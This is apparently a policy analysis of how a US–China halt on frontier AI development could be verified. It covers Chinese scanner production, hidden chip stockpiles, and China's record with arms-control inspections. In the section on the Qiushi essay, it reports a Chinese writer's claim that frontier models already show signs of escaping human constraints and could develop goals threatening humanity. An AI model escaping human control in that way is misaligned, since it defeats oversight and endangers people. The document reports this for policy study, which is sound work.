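Foreign sales records become less useful once China can make its own scanners. According to ChinaTechNews, SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, since September 2025. Aishengna has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's older lithography company. Aishengna plans to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first ones.

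The Straits Times reports that the machines are far from matching ASML's and need more testing. It quotes JP Morgan analysts, who point out that making a handful of tools is different from making them reliable enough for thousands of production runs. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited output in 2026. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion systems that year.

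China is also developing EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, and WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed the development effort in October 2026. That month, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described a 15-watt source with 90% domestic components, whereas the sources in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred watts. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also sees China well behind.

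| Source | Machine | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | Immersion | About 5 made | 2026 |
| The Straits Times | Immersion | About 20 more made | 2027 |
| Low and colleagues | Immersion | Commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| James | Immersion | First viable scanner for 7-nanometre work | By 2038 |
| CNAS | EUV | Commercially viable | 2030 at the earliest |
| Low and colleagues | EUV | Commercial scale | Late 2030s |

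The forecasts for commercial scale come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), which the AI Futures Project helped produce. The paper uses ASML's history as a baseline and says that any forecast of commercial scale in the 2020s needs strong justification. The forecast could still be right despite the first Chinese machines, because five machines a year is not commercial scale. ChinaTechNews nevertheless presents the machines as an embarrassment for the forecasters, whose forecast was only a month old.

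But Chinese scanners matter for verification before they reach commercial scale, because a secret plant doesn't have to be profitable or use a competitive scanner. A Chinese machine running at only a tenth of the maximum rate that Fedasiuk and Torres calculate for ASML's could still expose 2,000 wafers a year. Even if only 5% of the dies worked, those wafers would be enough for about 2,900 H100-equivalents, which is almost a significant quantity. The balance therefore becomes less reliable as soon as the first usable Chinese scanner leaves the factory without an independent record.

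If Aishengna meets its targets and then stays at 20 machines a year, it will have made 85 by the end of 2030, nearly as many as Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024. Inspectors would have to trace perhaps 25 Chinese scanners under an agreement that started in 2027, but several times as many under one that started in 2031, mostly using Chinese records.

Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by monitoring the scanner factories as well as the fabs. Counting 20 enormous machines a year as they leave a factory would be far easier than counting thousands of Ascend chips a day. The Japanese suppliers could also report their sales of critical parts for as long as Aishengna needs them. The agreement should cover scanner factories from its first day, even if their machines do not yet work well.

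Domestic EUV machines would be a less urgent problem than domestic immersion scanners. An EUV scanner can print a critical layer in one exposure, which would reduce the total in the example above from about 120 to 84. EUV would give a secret plant finer features and probably a better yield, but the plant could make Ascend-class dies without it.

### Hidden dies and chips

A stockpile of dies or finished chips would not appear in any of this evidence. It needs no scanner, photoresist or new building, and perhaps only a few people would know about it. Inspectors might learn of it from an informant or an unexplained gap in production records. Otherwise they would probably have to wait until someone packaged the dies or ran the chips.

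A running cluster is only slightly easier to find than stored chips. The 6,300 Ascend 950s in a significant quantity would fill about 120 cabinets. If each chip and its share of the supporting equipment drew between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts, the cluster would need roughly 6 to 9 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more, so inspectors would have to know which chips were inside.

Experience with smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that hidden stocks would be hard to find. Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports, but its median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000. If the median is right, investigators had documented less than half of the chips, even though the chips had been bought and sold and many were presumably in use, which would leave far more traces than a sealed store.

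A hidden stock does not grow by itself, which helps inspectors. If its owner hid 3,200 H100-equivalents before the agreement began and added nothing, the stock would be the same size ten years later, while the small plant with the slow Chinese scanner would make about 29,000 in that time. In a long search, inspectors should therefore give priority to hidden production, and rely mainly on the opening inventory and strict accounting at declared plants to limit hidden stocks.

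### How long a search could work

The MIRI draft depends on the AI chip supply chain being hard to replicate in secret. Scher and colleagues base their confidence on the small number of companies that can do each step, and Koopmanschap and Barten base theirs on the size and complexity of a fab. Both arguments are convincing for a secret plant on the scale of SMIC's, but less so for one that makes a few thousand wafers a year with diverted equipment, especially with the Chinese government's help.

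Alexander's post on Plan A in Astral Codex Ten gives two different estimates. First, a secret project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Second, a dangerous AI could eventually be trained on hardware that a university might own. At that point anyone could hide enough computers, so Alexander wants the plan to achieve its aims before "a few decades" have passed. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a short summary of the post, appears to merge these estimates when it describes a ten-year window before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

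The time available for a search depends mostly on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation required. The significant quantity of 3,200 H100-equivalents is 200 times the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, which has 16. If the computation required halves every *h* years, a single unmonitored cluster could do the same work after:

*T* = *h* × log₂(3,200 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.6 × *h*

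This takes less than eight years if the significant quantity halves every year, and about 15 if it halves every two years. Inspectors would no longer be able to find a dangerous project well before then, because the number of wafers a hidden plant needs would fall each year. After five annual halvings, the significant quantity would be 100 H100-equivalents, or about ten wafers of Ascend 950s at a 35% yield.

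Ordinary consumer devices could shorten the time further. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's current phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody could assemble that many in secret now, but the plan recommends limiting or redesigning consumer chips if their production seems likely to roughly double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. A secret project that needed less computation would need fewer devices.

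A shorter limit is a bigger problem for the MIRI halt than for Plan A, which aims to finish by 2040. For a search to stay useful for 30 years, the MIRI draft's research restrictions would have to slow algorithmic progress to about one halving every four years, and inspectors at SMIC and Aishengna could not enforce those restrictions.

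## Whether China would accept inspection of its chip industry

Most of these methods depend on China's consent. Inspectors cannot retest rejected dies at SMIC or count scanners leaving Aishengna's factory unless Beijing lets them in, and it does not appear to have said publicly whether it would. China's chip policy suggests that Beijing would refuse. The evidence that it would accept is newer and more limited, and consists mainly of growing concern in China about losing control of AI.

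### Self-reliance as a national goal

Chinese leaders treat dependence on foreign chips as a weakness that other states can exploit. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and named high-end chips among the technologies China had to master. That October the party adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several industries, listing integrated circuits first.

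Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?", 2026) sets out the reasoning for party readers in Hongqi Wengao, a sister journal of the party's theory magazine, Qiushi. Yang admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips and that Chinese AI software is immature. Yang's remedy is a "self-reliant and controllable" development path, built on China's electricity supply, its complete range of industries and the state's ability to concentrate resources. Yang also sees foreign pressure as useful, because it forces Chinese engineers to look for breakthroughs in basic designs and software instead of copying. The journal presented the essay as one of three expert views for readers' reference, so it is not a statement of policy. But someone who thinks the blockade is making China stronger would probably not let inspectors into the fabs to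 end it.

Huawei is the company most closely identified with this policy. The United States restricted its suppliers in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. In June 2025 the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, ran a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Ren said Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones, but linking many of them together could make up the difference. Foreign inspectors at Huawei's suppliers would be inspecting an industry that the party press presents as proof that sanctions have failed.

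Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now to build its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chip supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in describing the Chinese industry as weak, and buyers may also have ordered little because they feared Washington would change the rules again.

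Chinese regulators have already objected to American monitoring of chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Cameras and counting software at SMIC would raise the same suspicion in a more sensitive place.

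### Why chip plants are more sensitive than data centres

Inspecting either a data centre or a fab could help Washington design sanctions, but sanctions could do more harm to a fab. If inspectors reported that a data centre held 50,000 Ascends, the United States could punish the owner but could do little to stop the chips from working. A fab needs a continuous supply of photoresist, spare parts and maintenance, much of it from abroad. An inspector's list of the machines at SMIC, with their makers and condition, would show which supplies to cut off first.

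American officials already use information about China's chip industry to support restrictions on it, as the House Select Committee did with toolmakers' sales records. In 2024 engineers opened a Huawei Ascend chip and found a die made by TSMC. In response, by January 2025 the Commerce Department had put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies and tightened its rules for foundries, which cut off Huawei's main source of foreign dies.

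Yield data would be especially useful to a sanctions planner. One immersion scanner could support about 200,000 Ascend 950s a year at a yield of 35%, but only about 57,000 at 10%. A planner who knew the true yield could work out how many chips China would lose for each scanner blocked, and whether existing controls were working.

Chinese media have made this argument about much less intrusive requests. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked semiconductor companies for data on their stocks, production times and customers. Chinese state media called the request extortion and warned that the answers could expose Chinese companies to sanctions. Companies could withhold figures they considered confidential, but a halt regime would require those figures.

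Chinese law would also obstruct inspection. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In 2023 the legislature widened the definition of espionage to include the transfer of documents and data related to national security. An SMIC engineer who discussed yield with a foreign inspector could be at legal risk unless a new law or treaty expressly permitted it.

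Data centre inspections would also expose secrets, such as military workloads and the trained models of Chinese companies, and inspectors who learned who was using the chips might do more immediate damage than inspectors who learned SMIC's yield. Washington already has access to some information about the fabs, since American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers know what they sold. Fab inspectors would mostly add information about yield, the condition of the machines, and the identity of domestic and illicit suppliers. Managed access could keep some of this hidden, but China would still fear disclosure as long as the United States used export controls to hold the industry back.

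### Chemical plants

China's experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it can accept foreign inspectors at commercial plants. China ratified the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect, and declared former chemical weapons plants. It also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and in some cases reports how much they make each year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times.

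Those visits are much less intrusive than the inspections a chip regime would need. Depending on the chemicals involved, the OPCW gives a plant two to five days' notice and stays for one to four days. Inspectors check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and whether it is making anything banned. They are not stationed at the plant and do not try to account for every tonne it produces. The OPCW also keeps the data confidential, and other states have not used it to build a campaign of sanctions against China's chemical industry.

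China also benefits from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells its troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. A halt agreement would have to give Beijing a comparable reason to accept inspectors.

The convention also gives members a stronger power, to request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. No member is known to have used it, so China's response is untested. A dispute in 1993, before the convention took effect, suggests how China might react. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port, with American experts present, found none. The United States refused to apologise, and the incident is still well known in China as an example of American bullying.

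China also resisted a World Health Organization (WHO) plan for a second stage of its inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The plan included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and a Chinese health official rejected it in July 2021. Beijing seems to accept routine visits that apply to everyone far more readily than visits that begin with an accusation, and a search for undeclared fabs would mostly involve the latter.

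### Nuclear sites

China's agreement with the IAEA is voluntary because China is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, which took effect in 1989, China lists civilian facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. Its inspections have included reactors and a centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province that enriches uranium.

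The Shaanxi enrichment plant is the closest parallel to a fab in China's record of accepting inspections, because enrichment, like chipmaking, is an industrial process with valuable secrets. But Russia supplied the plant's centrifuges. China later built enrichment plants to its own design, and as far as is publicly known, the IAEA doesn't inspect them. If Beijing made the same distinction for chips, it might be more willing to let inspectors see imported ASML scanners than Aishengna's.

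In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, but its version mainly requires reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. It gives inspectors much less access than they have in those states. The IAEA's role in China also differs from the one a chip inspectorate would have, because China may lawfully keep nuclear material outside its safeguards agreement. Material missing from a Chinese plant would therefore not have the same significance as it would in Japan.

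Some of China's nuclear openness has proved easy to reverse. For years China told the IAEA how much civilian plutonium it held, under voluntary guidelines that nine states had agreed on, but it stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016. Declarations of chip production would need to be binding, since China could stop making voluntary ones when the figures mattered most.

China has also kept the option of producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each announced that they no longer produce it. China is believed to have stopped decades ago but has never made such a promise. This is a more worrying precedent for a chip halt than the safeguards agreement, because it concerns industrial output and a state that wants to be able to catch up.

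### The test ban and the smaller arsenal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a more encouraging precedent for a halt. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve the American lead in experience. China still signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, two months after its last announced test. Neither country has ratified it, but China hosts some of the treaty's monitoring stations.

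During the negotiations, China tried to make inspections harder to start. It opposed letting intelligence from national technical means trigger them and wanted a high voting threshold. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection, rather than a simple majority of 26. When it signed the treaty, China declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights to infringe its sovereignty, including the use of espionage or human intelligence.

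That declaration matters for the search for hidden chip plants, which would rely on satellite images, intercepted messages and informants. China would probably argue that American intelligence alone should not be enough to justify inspecting a site. North Korea took a similar position in 1993, but China objected before any accusation had been made, and its objection led to a compromise that other states accepted. The test ban is weak evidence of whether China would accept regular factory inspections, because test-ban inspectors would look for traces of an explosion in the ground.

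China has been least willing to disclose the size and location of its nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would happily join nuclear talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The two governments held arms-control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

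China argues that openness about nuclear weapons helps the stronger side. A small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive, and an enemy who knows where every missile is could try to destroy them all. Huawei, with less than 4% of Nvidia's output, is in an even weaker position relative to its rival than China is relative to the United States in nuclear weapons. But SMIC's fabs can keep producing chips in known buildings while American satellites photograph them, whereas a small missile force depends on secrecy to be useful. The nuclear argument therefore applies mainly to facts that would help Washington cut off supplies, and it would be much weaker if the export controls ended.

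### American visits to Chinese companies

Chinese companies have let American officials in when keeping them out would have hurt the companies more. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set deadlines for cases in which a foreign government delayed its checks on exported goods. If 60 days passed without a visit, the department could put the company on its "Unverified List", and after another 60 days it could impose much harsher restrictions. China's commerce ministry began to help arrange visits, and in August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from the list.

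The US Commerce Department put YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, on its Unverified List in October 2022 and moved it to the more severe Entity List that December. Chinese chip executives therefore have reason to see visits by American officials as part of the sanctions system. Such visits did take place, which sets a practical precedent, but they are a poor basis for trust. The officials were also checking only what had happened to American goods, a much narrower task than counting a plant's own production.

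### The Qiushi essay

A change in how Chinese party media describe the danger of AI supports the other side of the argument. On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even threaten human survival, and Qing Yuan argues that no country could control such risks alone. Qiushi's website republished the part containing this warning on 27 November.

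*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst of intelligence". Party media do not yet share one view of AI risk. Five months earlier, Yang's essay in the sister journal had dismissed panic about machines replacing people and described AI as a tool without any will of its own.

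The Qiushi essay's proposals are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control and asks for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also defends each state's right to choose how it regulates AI. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so that successful projects can build trust. It criticizes the poor enforcement of existing rules but does not mention inspection.

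Qing Yuan also blames several rounds of unilateral export controls by "individual countries" for splitting the AI supply chain and destroying trust between the major powers. The essay says this loss of trust has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. China's main complaint against the country that would be asking for a halt therefore appears in the same essay as the best reason for China to accept one.

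Other Chinese statements go further towards a slowdown. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily, that the world needs an efficient international body with the power to act. Zeng would rather slow down slightly and lay a firm foundation for safety than rush into a disaster that humanity could not undo. China Daily published the argument in English in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng places the greater duty on countries with advanced technology, which a Chinese reader would probably take to mean primarily the United States.

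The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. A recent Chinese safety framework says that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But Thorbecke also notes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A request to inspect Chinese fabs would raise that suspicion even more than a call to slow down.

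### What a halt would offer China

Apart from fear of losing control, China might accept inspections because a halt would also bind the United States, which has far more computing power and better access to the most advanced chips. If Chinese leaders expect to lose an open race, they should prefer an agreement that stops both sides, even if it requires inspections. This argument comes from outside observers, and no Chinese official is on record applying it to chip plants.

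China's willingness to accept inspection also depends on what its leaders expect from its chip industry and from AI. If they believed Epoch AI's forecast that production of Ascend chips with Chinese memory will grow rapidly up to 2028, they might want to postpone a halt until the industry was stronger, much as China finished its last nuclear tests before signing the test ban. If they expected AI to become dangerous before 2028, they would have less reason to wait. The Qiushi essay suggests that the second view now has some support in Beijing, but outsiders don't know how much.

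### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks have produced much less than inspection would require. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that, when the analysis appeared, only Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The two governments made further announcements in September and November.

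| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government talks on AI, with no lasting process |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue, announced by China |
| September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
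| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

Both governments confirmed the September agreement in nearly the same words. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round would take place in November. The American version, quoted beside the Chinese one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "by November" and calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". That name comes from Trump's dislike of the term AI and doesn't indicate that the two sides agreed to discuss superintelligence in the MIRI team's sense.

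None of the announced results limits computing power or gives either side inspection rights. Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

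At Shenzhen, President Trump was a more obvious obstacle to a treaty than Xi. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Xi can more easily support cooperation while Washington rejects binding rules, because nobody then asks China what it would open to inspection.

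Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi described the relationship as one of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. A one-sided inspection of Chinese fabs would be hard to reconcile with any of those terms.

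Even with political support, Beijing might have trouble deciding who should negotiate. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese bodies with an interest in frontier AI, including the armed forces and the ministries for industry, foreign affairs and state security. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Inspecting chip plants would make the problem worse, since the industry ministry promotes the companies that inspectors would need to visit.

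### The draft export controls of October 2026

China's proposed export controls give some indication of what it wants to protect. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

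The draft covers what leaves China, so it is only indirect evidence of what foreigners may see inside the country. But it distinguishes using a system from knowing how to build one, and it protects that knowledge. A similar distinction could work in a fab, where inspectors would record the number of wafers without learning the process recipe. The draft also covers computing clusters, which suggests that officials regard the design of large AI systems as valuable too. Inspectors who recorded how the chips in a data centre were connected might therefore run into the controls sooner than inspectors who counted dies at SMIC.

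Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce is thus starting to collect records like those American export controls already create. These records could eventually support a Chinese declaration on clusters built abroad, but the ministry is collecting them for its own purposes and has not offered to share them.

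### Chinese views on verification

No well-known statement by a Chinese official or scholar supports or opposes foreign inspectors in chip plants, though one may exist in specialist literature. The nearest statements concern verification in general. In September 2024, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in Venice in calling for research on ways to verify AI safety claims across borders. Their call does not commit the Chinese government to using these methods.

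Researchers at Tsinghua University have had more contact with American counterparts than most. Xiao and colleagues report that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. The talks have produced three reports on terminology. This work is slow but useful, since the two governments cannot yet agree on a name for their own dialogue.

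Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, says the talks have not gone further because nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. Sun adds that problems of verification and trust make discussion even harder, and recommends deepening the principles the two sides already share and cooperating on less sensitive matters first. Sun is discussing military AI and nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning probably applies to fabs if Beijing regards advanced chips as a strategic capability.

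Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) raise a different objection in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They argue that comparisons with nuclear technology overlook differences in how AI works and spreads, and that a Cold War frame ignores everyone but two powers. They support international cooperation on AI safety under a model that suits the technology. Proposals for chip inspection borrow heavily from the IAEA and from Soviet–American treaties, so Chinese negotiators could use this argument to reject the whole approach. They would find it harder to reject a system modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has many members, covers ordinary industry and is one under which inspectors already visit Chinese plants.

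## Terms of access and responses to refusal

A negotiator could answer some of Beijing's objections by changing the terms of inspection. The United States could offer to open its own plants, accept inspectors from third countries, promise not to use inspection data for sanctions, or relax some export controls. Access could also begin at packaging sites and widen later. Beijing would ask whether Washington could honor each offer.

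### Equal inspection

Equal inspection would answer the complaint that foreigners want to inspect only Chinese plants. But the plants that matter most to Nvidia are in Taiwan and South Korea, and the best lithography scanners come from the Netherlands, so Washington would be offering access that others control. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. South Korea and the Netherlands would have to open their plants under rules they had no vote on.

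Taiwan is harder still because Beijing claims the island and would reject any arrangement that treated it as a state, while Taipei would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under a three-way agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar agreement might settle the legal problem, but TSMC would still worry about who saw the inspection results.

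Scher and colleagues cite a 1998 US law that made private companies accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Chinese negotiators would surely ask for the same right or insist that Congress leave it out of any law implementing the halt.

The same rules could also affect countries differently. Article VIII of the draft restricts research into better chipmaking processes and more powerful AI chips. Freezing this research would preserve SMIC's disadvantage against TSMC, and Huawei might have to abandon its next generations of chips. Negotiators could exempt Chinese research up to the level that American and Taiwanese firms have already reached. Inspectors would then have to establish the normal yield for each new process.

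### Inspectors from third countries

The draft lets the inspected state approve the members of a challenge inspection team. Negotiators could go further and exclude Americans from all teams in China. Singapore and Malaysia could supply inspectors, since both have chip plants and work with the United States and China. But Malaysia's strength is in packaging and testing, and most engineers who know advanced fabs come from the United States or places with close ties to it. Neutral teams would therefore be easier to assemble for packaging sites than for SMIC's fabs.

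Beijing would still worry about spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China would check every inspector's name, so it could verify a US promise to keep Americans off the teams, but it could not verify a promise not to use inspectors from other countries to spy.

Neutral inspectors would make little difference under the current draft. Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections, to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered.

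### Limits on the use of inspection data

Article X requires challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the unfiltered transfer. Nothing in the draft stops the US Commerce Department from using SMIC's yield data to plan new sanctions.

Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule" as a possible model. Under this rule, an intelligence agency needs a partner's permission to pass on what that partner has shared. A chip agreement could similarly forbid any use of a plant's data except to judge compliance. The United States would struggle to prove that it was keeping this promise, because officials would still remember the yield figures they had read, and the department could later find another source for something it already knew. Congress could also seek the data. The 1998 chemical weapons law, for example, protects companies'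 confidential data from public release but lets congressional committees request it.

It would be safer if Washington did not receive the figures. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run calculations without revealing the underlying data. They designed it to check AI workloads, but the same kind of system could process SMIC's logs. American officials would learn whether wafers, dies and chips balanced within the agreed margin, and would see the underlying records only for months when the totals did not balance. Washington also has a reason to want this, because under equal inspection Beijing would otherwise receive the unfiltered results from American and Taiwanese plants.

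### Relief from controls and the bills before Congress

Relief from export controls would probably be worth more to Beijing than any other offer, but Congress is moving to tighten them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed stricter chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

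| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on a promise of relief |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | The president could not offer the best chips until about mid-2028, and Congress could block lesser ones |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock monitoring for exported AI chips | Inspectors could trace chips sold as relief more easily, but Beijing already suspects such features |
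| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of ASML and Tokyo Electron machines, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | Help for SMIC's machines would need American permission |

A president can relax the Commerce Department's own rules but cannot repeal a law. It is also not clear that a change of party in the White House would help. Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democrat, supports all three bills, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Beijing had condemned the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

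Chinese negotiators could also point to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. The US government found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not lift the restriction until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions.

American allies might be more willing than the United States to offer relief. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act, which would also cover support for machines already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. But the Netherlands has its own export licences, so China would need both the US and Dutch governments to agree.

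A narrow promise to allow servicing looks more credible than a broad one about sales. Faisal reports that congressional negotiators softened the MATCH Act to require American permission for ASML to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning it outright. The Commerce Department could license servicing for machines on the inspectors' list and renew the licences as long as the inspectors had access. Each licence would last six months, to match the scanners' maintenance cycle. Each side would act in small steps and lose little if the other stopped. Officials would also learn from the licence applications where the machines were. A president could keep this promise without a new law, provided that the final bill preserves the licensing power, though a successor could still break it.

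The MIRI draft would require much more of the United States. It sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties, which would conflict with the AI Overwatch Act. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, even within a single country, so the United States could veto a delivery from Aishengna to SMIC, and China could veto one from ASML to a fab in Arizona. Neither Congress nor China's party leadership would easily accept these vetoes.

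### Whether export controls help or hinder verification

Supporters of export controls can argue that low Chinese output makes verification easier. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. If easing the controls tripled Huawei's output, a 1% counting error would grow from 8,800 to 26,400 H100-equivalents. The controls also leave SMIC dependent on scanners whose serial numbers ASML knows.

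The opposing argument is that controls give Chinese firms a reason to replace those suppliers and hide the results. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper Barath Harithas wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from its whole supply chain, including chip design software. Harithas expects China to keep its manufacturing capacity and yields opaque, so the United States might discover major Chinese advances one or two years late. He still supports the controls because he thinks they raise the scale China needs to compete.

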